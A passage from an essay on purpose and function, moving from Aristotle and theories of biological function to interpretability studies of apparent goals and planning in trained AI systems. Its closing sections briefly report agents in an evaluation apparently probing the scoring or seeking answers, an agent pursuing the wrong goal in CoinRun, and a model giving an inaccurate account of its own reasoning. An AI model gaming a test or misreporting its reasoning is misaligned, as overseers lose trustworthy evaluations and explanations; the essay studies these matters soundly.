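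If winter rain, Aristotle's example, is too regular to be a coincidence, his argument seems to imply that it has an end too. According to Scharle, most scholars now think that this end is the growth of the corn. Mariska Leunissen suggests instead that farmers use the rain to grow their crops, although it does not fall for that purpose.

Scharle herself thinks winter rain has an end of its own, which has nothing to do with corn. For Aristotle, water naturally moves down to its proper place. It falls in winter, when the sun recedes, and evaporates when the sun returns. This cycle imitates the circular motion of the heavens. Summer storms have a different cause and are not part of the cycle, so they have no end.

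On this reading, Aristotle has a better reply to his opponent. The opponent agrees that winter rain is not a coincidence, and that the animals that survive go on producing others like themselves. Since both are the same sort of repeating process, he should not call the animals' teeth a coincidence either. This is ingenious, but the opponent has just explained the rain by cooling, without mentioning an end. He could say that animals also reproduce their kind by necessity and, like the rain, have no purpose.

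### Purpose without deliberation

In the same chapter, Aristotle also argues that the steps of a natural process lead to its result just as the steps of a craft do. If nature made houses, then, it would make them as builders do. Builders take each step for the sake of the house, so he concludes that the steps of a natural process must also be for the sake of their result. He finds this most obvious in animals that make things without inquiry or deliberation, such as spiders and swallows. He extends it to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down for nourishment.

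Aristotle argues that a plant can have a purpose even though it never considers what to do, since "Art does not deliberate." He presumably means that a skill can guide the work without the worker thinking through each step. A practised potter, for example, doesn't ask herself how hard to press the clay. Aristotle compares nature to a doctor who treats himself, because in both cases the source of the change is in the thing that changes.

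So Aristotle relies here on the form of the animal, roughly the organisation that makes it the kind of animal it is. He can't appeal to a thought of the end, which he used to explain how a man gets up to walk for his health. A natural thing starts from an internal principle and develops towards the same completed form unless something prevents it. The form of the adult exists before the child does, because "man is born from man", and the child's parents already had sharp front teeth and broad molars.

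This avoids backward causation, since the parents come first. But it does not explain why the form that parents pass on includes teeth that suit their work. Aristotle did not have to explain how such a form began, because he thought there had always been human beings, but anyone who thinks that species have a beginning does have to explain it.

### How past chewing explains a present tooth

Natural selection explains why teeth suit their work. The teeth of the child's distant ancestors varied slightly, and some ground food better than others. Animals with the better teeth got more nourishment from the same food and left more surviving offspring. The offspring inherited similar teeth, so such teeth became more common.

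A small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population have better molars and that each of them leaves on average 1.05 surviving offspring for every one that each of the others leaves. For simplicity, suppose too that each animal has a single parent and inherits its teeth. The ratio of better-equipped animals to the others after n generations is then

(1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

The two groups are equal in number after about 94 generations, and after about 188, 99 per cent of the population has the better molars. If all the food had been soft enough to swallow whole, and the molars had made no other difference, they would have had no advantage, and the proportion would have stayed at 1 per cent apart from chance fluctuations. So the ancestors' chewing is a cause of the child's having such molars, by the same test that showed the driver's belief was a cause of her turn.

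Every cause in this explanation comes before the tooth. "Chewing" can refer to a kind of activity or to a particular instance of it, such as the child's chewing an apple next Tuesday. Past instances helped to produce the tooth, and the tooth will produce further instances, but there is no causal loop because no particular act of chewing is among its own causes. If a dentist has to remove the molar before the child ever uses it, it still grew because of what molars had done for her ancestors. The explanation therefore also covers teeth that never perform their function, which an explanation by her own future chewing could not.

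Aristotle's opponent had already seen that survival might explain why animals have parts that suit them. But in his account, animals seem to come together by chance and then live or die as they are, whereas natural selection can build up useful teeth from many small inherited differences. New variations arise whether or not they are useful, but it is no coincidence that the useful ones spread. Step 4 of Aristotle's argument therefore leaves out the possibility that teeth are regularly useful because animals with useful teeth left more offspring, though nothing aimed at that result.

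Some biologists call this way of explaining apparent purposes "teleonomy", to distinguish it from a teleology that would make the future a cause of the past.

### The taste for sugar

The difference between past and present benefits is easy to overlook in teeth, because they are still useful. It is clearer in our taste for sugar. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, sweetness signals calories, which our ancestors often struggled to find. Foragers who could taste sweetness knew which plants were worth gathering, and those who were better at finding calories tended to have more surviving children.

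Consider someone who gets far too many calories and too few vitamins. *Adaptation executors*, an article on the website LessWrong, points out that if her sense of taste aimed at what would benefit her now, one might expect her to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. If her sense of taste is the product of what benefited her ancestors, she should still like cheeseburgers. People with such diets generally do, so past selection is a better predictor of behaviour than present benefit when the two predictions differ.

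Telling someone that sugar is rotting her teeth doesn't make a cake taste less sweet. If she refuses the cake, she does so because she wants to keep her teeth, not because her sense of taste has changed. This counts against the possible reply that her sense of taste does aim at her benefit but has out-of-date information about what is good for her, like the driver who doesn't know that the supermarket has moved. The driver will take a different road if her passenger tells her where the shop is now.

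Some inherited traits do respond to present needs. For example, people usually stop feeling thirsty when they have drunk enough. Past selection explains this too, because ancestors whose thirst varied with their need for water presumably did better than those who were always thirsty or never thirsty.

### Wright and Millikan on what a function is

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a general definition in his 1973 article "Functions". The function of X is Y, he said, if X is there because it does Y, and Y is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts circulate blood and also make a sound, but they are there only because they circulate blood, so the definition gives them the right function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, says that Wright's article decisively changed the direction of the debate and that much later work in effect refined his idea.

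But "X is there because it does Y" seems to raise the problem of backward causation again. Cheng (2016), in *A Plea for the Plurality of Function*, calls it "time-reversed causality", since a heart can't pump blood until it exists. Wright thought that X could be there because it is true *now* that things of that kind do Y. He rejected the more obvious solution, which is to read his formula as saying that hearts are there because earlier hearts pumped blood.

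Millikan (1989) objects in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that Wright does not explain how a truth about the present could cause something else to be so at present. Her own definition refers to the past. Roughly, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function, partly because they had the copied features, and it exists because they performed it. A molar is for grinding because earlier molars ground food and this helped to spread the genes for growing them. Her definition also allows a new thing to get its function from whatever produced it. A can opener of a completely new design is for opening cans because its maker intended it to be, even if it does not work.

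Some philosophers objected that William Harvey knew in the seventeenth century what the heart was for, although he knew nothing about natural selection. Millikan replies that she is claiming to have found what functions are, not describing what people have in mind when they talk about them. Similarly, people could recognise water before anyone knew that it was H₂O.

Her definition has the advantage of explaining how things can fail to do what they are for. A molar may be too decayed to chew with, but it is still for chewing. Some things even fail typically. Perhaps most mating displays attract no mate, but attracting one is still what they are for. So a thing's function can't be defined as what things of its kind typically do.

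The definition has stranger results for new traits. Suppose a mutation gives an animal the first ridged molars in its lineage, and they grind grass very well. The molars are for chewing, because they are copies of earlier molars. But the ridges have no function, because no earlier ridges helped to produce them. The same ridges in the animal's distant descendants will have a function. This result is correct if a function is supposed to explain why something is there, since the first ridges are there because of a mutation and not because they grind grass.

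Millikan's own example is more extreme. Molecules come together by accident beside you and form your exact double. On her definition, your double's heart is not for pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function. She admits that many people find this hard to accept. She answers that the double merely has the marks of purpose, as fool's gold has the marks of gold, and that in the real world nothing so complex has ever existed without the right kind of history.

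But suppose the double collapsed because its heart had stopped. A doctor would say the heart had failed, without first asking where it came from, whereas Millikan would have to say it had merely stopped, since on her account it had no function to fail at.

Traits that have lost their use raise a different problem. Some fish that live in dark caves still grow the beginnings of eyes, which they inherited from ancestors that could see. According to the rough definition, these eyes are for seeing, which seems to make every healthy fish of the species defective. If we counted only fairly recent selection, the eyes would have no function once sight had stopped helping the fish for long enough. The idea of a function doesn't determine exactly how long that is, but we should expect some vagueness when a part loses its use gradually.

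### Functions as contributions to a whole

Other philosophers explain functions without appealing to history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, Ernest Nagel, whose account of self-correcting systems seemed to cover the marble, tried to restate claims about functions as claims about necessary conditions. He took "the heart's function is to pump blood" to mean that animals with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart.

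Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, replies that an artificial pump can do the heart's work. Likewise, a man with dentures can chew without natural teeth. Even in someone who has had no surgery, the left kidney is for removing waste, although the right one could do it alone.

Cummins thinks that Nagel and most others made a deeper mistake in assuming that a thing's function explains why it is there. In his view, what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence. We can explain why a sundial has an upright piece by saying that it casts a shadow that tells the time, but only because somebody put it there for that reason. Suppose instead that a stone fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. The stone's function is now to cast a shadow, but this function doesn't explain why the stone is there.

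For Cummins, functions explain what a larger system can do. As Millikan summarises his view, we explain a complex capacity by breaking it into simpler ones that add up to it. For example, a child can live on tough food because her front teeth cut it, her molars grind it, her saliva softens it and her throat muscles push it down. Each part's function is its contribution to the capacity, and we can give this explanation without citing anything later than the system's present organisation.

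The two accounts often agree about healthy organs but disagree about most of the difficult cases.

| Case | Function from history (Millikan) | Function from present contribution (Cummins) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy molar | Grinding food | Grinding food |
| Molar too decayed to use | Grinding food | None |
| First ridges in a lineage | None | Grinding grass |
| Heart of an accidental double | None | Pumping blood |
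| Cloud in the water cycle | None | Producing rain |

Millikan uses the cloud to object to Cummins's account of functions. If we want to explain how soil stays moist enough for plants, the cloud contributes by producing rain, so on his account producing rain is arguably its function. But clouds are not for anything, as Aristotle's opponent would have agreed. Millikan concludes that Cummins has explained what it is to function *as* a rain producer or a pump, which is different from having a purpose.

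Animals have hearts partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, though Cummins is right that a heart's own beating didn't bring it into existence. In his sundial example, the fallen stone was there before anyone used it, so the example shows only that a use must come before a thing to explain the thing's presence.

The accounts therefore seem to answer different questions. A surgeon who wants to know what will happen if she removes an organ needs to know what it contributes now, and its ancestry is at most a clue. Someone who asks why human beings have molars needs to know their history. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* tries to combine the two accounts by adding a condition about a part's origins to Cummins's kind of analysis. That condition could exclude the cloud, but it would also deny a function to the double's heart.

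### Whether this is still teleology

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* reports that people largely regard teleological notions as ineliminable from biology, because they play an important part in its explanations. They do so even though natural selection seems to explain functional parts by ordinary causes, and Millikan calls the explanation of such a part "a straightforward historical explanation".

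The two claims are compatible. "Molars are broad in order to grind food" still explains molars by what they are for, and natural selection explains what makes it true. Unlike most causal explanations, it explains a thing by an effect that things of its kind have. In an example from Cummins, a glacier leaves a hollow in a rock that people later use to hold holy water. The hollow is there because of the glacier and not because it holds water, whereas grinding food does help explain molars. Cummins's own account keeps less of the old idea, since it isn't meant to explain why a part is there.

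But a function of this kind need not be a goal of the organism. The child's taste for sugar exists because it led her ancestors to calories, and they left more children as a result. She wants something sweet, but she may never have heard of calories and need not want children. Many adults use contraception, which would be hard to understand if they had all inherited the goal of leaving descendants rather than desires that used to lead to descendants.

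We can also separate the two by intervention. If the child learns that her soup is too hot, she will wait before eating it, but her molars will come through broad even if she will never eat anything but soup. No state of the tooth represents grinding, so we can't direct it towards a different end as we could by changing the driver's belief or the torpedo's setting. We could change the genes that control its growth, but that would only give the tooth a different shape.

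Millikan connects functions and goals more closely than this. She thinks people's conscious intentions also have proper functions, which match what the intentions are about, and that the contents of intentions depend partly on history. So she concludes that your accidental double has no purposes, which is much harder to believe than her claim about its heart. Suppose the double reaches for a glass of water, and someone slides the glass to the left. If its hand follows the glass and it stops reaching once it has drunk, we have the same evidence that it wants the water as we would have for anyone else.

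## Trained AI systems: whether an attributed goal is inside the system

An engineer can learn what steers a torpedo from its design, but a trained AI system has no such design. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of simple calculations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs score well. The finished network may behave as if it had a goal, although nobody wrote one into it or knows in advance where to look for one.

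People attribute goals to such systems anyway, as they did to earlier computers. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett noticed that no part of the rival program stood for the rule "get the queen out early". Its early queen moves resulted from its other rules.

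### Attributing a goal in order to predict

Dennett did not think this made the remark false. He called the strategy behind it the intentional stance. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals. On his view, anything whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way really has beliefs and desires.

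This seems to count too many things as having goals. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to be there. *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) describes Dennett's answer that a system has goals only if we need the intentional stance to predict its behaviour. We don't need it for the lectern, because physics predicts the lectern's behaviour at least as well.

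But then it seems to matter who is predicting. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance even for people. Dennett replied that the Martian would miss something. Suppose a woman's husband calls to say he is bringing his boss to dinner and will buy wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her side of the call can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the road, so the listener's success would look like magic to him.

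McGregor and Chrisley object that a rolling rock would puzzle the Martian just as much. Someone who sees a smooth slope can predict that the rock will cross a line halfway down without calculating its bounces. So being able to predict what something will do without working out the details does not show that it has beliefs and desires.

Other philosophers, such as Jerry Fodor, make the stronger claim that for a system to want something is for it to contain a state that represents what it wants and helps to cause its behaviour. On this view, which applies the causal account of purpose to machines, the remark about the queen is a convenient shorthand and not literally true. Good predictions alone cannot show that a system contains such a state.

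### Predicting from where things end up

McGregor and Chrisley ask how much of the intentional stance someone could reinvent without any idea of belief or desire. They imagine a scientist who understands only physical objects. She studies a blob, one centimetre across, on the floor below a rugged slope. A ball rolls down the slope and, within five seconds, drops out of one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob is under the correct chute by the time the ball drops.

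The scientist wants to predict which side of the midline the blob will be on after three seconds. She has never seen its path, but she knows its top speed, say 2 centimetres a second. In the last two seconds the blob can cover only 4 centimetres, and each chute is 5 centimetres from the midline. So if the blob is going to be under the left chute after five seconds, it must already be on the left after three.

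The method still works if the ball and the blob are slightly unreliable. Suppose the scientist runs 100 trials and, in 50 of them, releases the ball in a way that should send it left. The ball takes the wrong chute in one of the 100 trials, and the blob ends up under the wrong chute in ten. The blob therefore went right in at most 11 of the 50 trials and left in at least 39, or 78 per cent.

McGregor and Chrisley call this way of predicting the "teleological stance" because the scientist works out what the blob will do from where it will end up. In principle, the scientist could instead list what the blob does after each possible way of releasing the ball. But the slope is so irregular that the list would have no visible pattern, whereas "the blob ends up under the ball" is short.

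Now suppose a shutter closes over the slope while the ball is rolling, and the scientist uses a magnet to divert the ball from the left chute to the right. The blob cannot detect this, so it goes left as usual. The teleological stance alone gives the wrong prediction. To predict correctly, the scientist has to ask where the blob would need to go if there were no magnet. McGregor and Chrisley point out that this imaginary situation without the magnet plays the part of a false belief, and being under the ball plays the part of a goal.

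The magnet also shows that the ball's arrival does not cause the blob's movement, since the blob moves the same way when the ball arrives somewhere else. The scientist uses a later event as a premise in her reasoning, just as someone can use Fermat's principle to work out a ray's path from its end point.

McGregor and Chrisley deliberately draw no conclusion about whether the blob has goals, but they note that it must somehow map the way the ball starts to the chute where the ball will come out. Something in the blob must therefore carry that information. It might be a state that stands for the left chute, or an enormous table that pairs each kind of release with a movement. The scientist would have to look inside the blob to find out which.

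### A rabbit at the end of the line

Researchers can record and change every number inside a neural network, though they usually don't know what the numbers mean. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, writes rhyming couplets.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its basic training is to predict the next token. Lindsey and colleagues expected such a model to write most of a line of rhyming verse without any particular ending in view, and to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

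1. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of Claude's calculations. It had 30 million "features", many of which become active only for one recognisable thing, such as a particular word or sound.
2. They chose a word that Claude had written and traced which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had contributed to those.
3. They returned to Claude itself, suppressed or strengthened the activity that matched certain features, and checked whether its output changed.

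The third stage is necessary because the readable network is an imperfect copy of Claude, so something that causes an output in the copy may not cause it in Claude.

In the main example, the first line of the couplet was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the causes of "rabbit", they found important ones at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

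When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains a comparison. The researchers also took a feature for "green", which does not rhyme, from another poem and activated it while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". This made Claude more likely to end the line with "green", but only when they did it at the line break.

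They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green" when they activated "green". When they activated "rabbit", it wrote about stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit.

### Why this is evidence of a present goal

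The features are active at the line break, and the word "rabbit" appears seven words later. If we had only watched Claude write both lines, we could not tell whether the features helped produce the word or merely accompanied something else that did. The interventions help settle this, because when the researchers change the features and keep the first line the same, both the last word of the second line and the words leading up to it change.

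The final "rabbit" can't cause "like". When the researchers insert "green", the word has not yet appeared in the poem, and in about three cases in ten the inserted word never appears. As with the driver and the supermarket, the behaviour depends on a present state that represents something later, whether or not the later thing comes about.

Claude's lines are often suited to the inserted word, so the result also passes the test that the nervous climber failed. For example, shelves can be green, and pages that hop lead naturally to a rabbit. The fit is sometimes poor, as when Claude described a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One attempt to insert "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represented something about the animal, not just the word's sound or spelling.

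The "rabbit" features therefore seem to be a goal representation, though a limited one. They last for only a line, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude would feel disappointment if the line ended with another rhyme, such as "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their readable network may have failed to capture such features in the others, or Claude may not always plan. Overall, their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. They describe their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as evidence of how common they are.

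### Other models that rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) complain that the evidence about Claude consists of a few persuasive examples, and that outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model. They and several other groups have since looked for the same thing in models that anyone can download.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a model plans. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to produce the word (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write words that prepare for the later one (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the network's activity is not enough, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has easily predictable later outputs but no need to plan.

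The clearest case is the choice between "a" and "an". A model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", and the natural answer is "an accountant". To write "an", the model must already have some information about the next word. In the Qwen-3 family of models, features for "accountant" were active before the models wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. Strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

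In couplets, by contrast, the larger Qwen-3 models usually began the second line with little planning. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then led the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyming features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had.

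Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about 23 models, including some from the same family. They took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to supply the missing word. If the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should choose a word ending in "-ick" for this line more often than chance. All the models restored the rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered a model towards a new rhyme, the lines it wrote prepared for that rhyme about as well.

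The test with the missing first line seems better at detecting preparation, because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small benefit from the words before it. But Maar and colleagues got their most consistent results by changing the model's activity at the last word of the first line, which is close to changing which word the model has to rhyme with. Those results show that the need to rhyme with "brick" affects the whole second line, but they don't show that the model has already settled on "trick".

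Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated these possibilities. They first trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, which worked well in the largest model of each of three families. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme, and did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line took the other couplet's rhyme when they replaced the activity in every layer.

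| Model | Replacing activity at the last word | Replacing activity at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but the replacement there makes much difference only in Gemma. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five "attention heads", components that copy information from one position in a text to another. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67 per cent and 2 per cent is too large to be explained by the small sample.

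Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of their models, one of which was Gemma-3-27B. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported replicating the result from Claude in two much smaller models. A note added in July 2026 withdraws part of this claim. In these models, the interventions work only at the last token before the rhyme and have no effect at the line break.

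Claude and Gemma seem to carry the rhyme forward from the line break, while Qwen and Llama go back to a word already in the text. All four can produce a decent couplet. Saying that each "wants the line to rhyme" predicts their behaviour about equally well, so on Dennett's view the description is equally justified for all of them. On the stronger view, we have good evidence of a state that stands for a later word in Claude, and much weaker evidence of one in Qwen and Llama, at least until they are near the end of the line.

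### A coin that moved

Game-playing agents raise the same question, and we can see what they are heading for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent became good at the game, and anyone watching would have said it wanted the coin.

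The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. So it had never been heading for the coin, or at least not only for the coin.

This resembles the decoy that separates the sound of a ship from the ship. It also shows that we can't infer an agent's goal from its training. The agent was rewarded for getting coins, so if functions come from a history of selection, as they do for teeth, the function of its behaviour was arguably to get coins. But having that function didn't mean that the coin guided its movements. The new test still leaves several possibilities open. The agent might represent the end of the level, or it might only have a habit of moving right whenever the way is clear.

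### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to define goals in AI systems without looking inside the systems. Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. They consider a thermostat whose heater someone has altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

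The same distinction applies to CoinRun. The training process adapts to where the coin is, since moving the coin around during training would have produced an agent that behaved differently. The finished agent often does not adapt in this way, so the claim that "the system" wants the coin may be true of the training process but false of the agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a numerical measure in the spirit of Dennett's view. For any proposed goal, it compares two predictions of a system's choices, one based on the assumption that the system pursues the goal with some degree of reliability and the other on the assumption that it chooses at random. The more the first prediction improves on the second, the more directed the system is towards that goal.

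Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right, and a fraction p of its choices lead towards the proposed goal, where p is at least a half. The improvement per choice, in bits, is then

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An agent that always moves towards the goal scores 1, one that does so 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.53, and one that does so half the time scores 0.

Suppose a simplified CoinRun agent always goes right. If the coin is always on the right, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both score 1, so we can't use the measure to choose between them. If we put the coin on the left in half the levels, "get the coin" drops to 0 and "reach the right-hand end" stays at 1. The score therefore depends on which situations we test, and a researcher who never thinks of moving the coin will not discover that "get the coin" is the wrong goal to attribute.

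A behavioural measure applies to systems whose insides nobody understands, and it can show that an attributed goal is wrong. But it gives the same score to any two systems that make the same choices, so it could not distinguish a blob that calculates where the ball will come out from one that uses an enormous table.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to look ahead. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error on eight-by-eight grids with four boxes. Its designers gave it no planning procedure or explicit model of the game.

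Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for such sequences, they asked, for each square of the grid, from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never".

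The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could find them only by letting each game finish. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the network's activity at an earlier moment, using only the activity associated with a single square. These classifiers did far better than others given the contents of the same square on the board, so the network had apparently computed something about its future moves that was not obvious from the position.

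When the researchers drew the predicted answers on the grid as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to marked squares. The paths changed as the network kept computing. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a route that turned out to be blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the path grew backwards from the marked square towards the box, much as the driver might plan a route backwards from the supermarket.

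Arrows that match later moves could still be a by-product of whatever controls the agent. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the activity corresponding to the arrows, and they report that this led the agent to form and carry out different plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found that a similar network contained a plan that had causal effects and predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) identifies parts of such a network that represent its tendency to move in a particular direction, soon or later in the game.

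Such a plan is a present state that we describe by mentioning the future, as we do with the solubility of a sugar lump. We label an arrow "the agent will push this box left" because of what usually happens later, but the activity is there before the push, and changing it changes what the agent does.

It is less clear that the network represents its goal as well as the means to it. The arrows describe a route, and the marked squares are visible on the board throughout. Perhaps the network has a state that stands for having the boxes on those squares, or perhaps it has only learned to build paths that finish there. We could test this by changing where the paths lead and seeing whether the whole route changed to suit the new destination. The experiments with "rabbit" and "green" come closer to this test, because the researchers changed the word at the end and Claude itself worked out how to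 reach it.

### What a claim about motive needs

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that a group of AI agents' actions during a test seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to understand how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

On Dennett's view, this claim is justified if it predicts the agents' behaviour better than its rivals. We would need cases where the two motives lead to different actions, since an agent that wants the answers may also have good reason to study the scoring. One could give the agents a full description of the scoring and see whether they stopped, and then do the same with the answers. This resembles the devaluation test for rats, but it satisfies the supposed desire instead of making its object unappealing.

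Behaviour of this kind would support, but not establish, the claim that a state inside the agents represented the goal of understanding the scoring and caused what they did. The agents' written reasoning would help too, but it can mislead. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school, but its features showed a rough estimate of the total alongside a separate calculation of the last digit. A written motive could be wrong in the same way. The evidence would be better if researchers could find such a state before the agents acted, change it, and see the agents pursue something else as a result.
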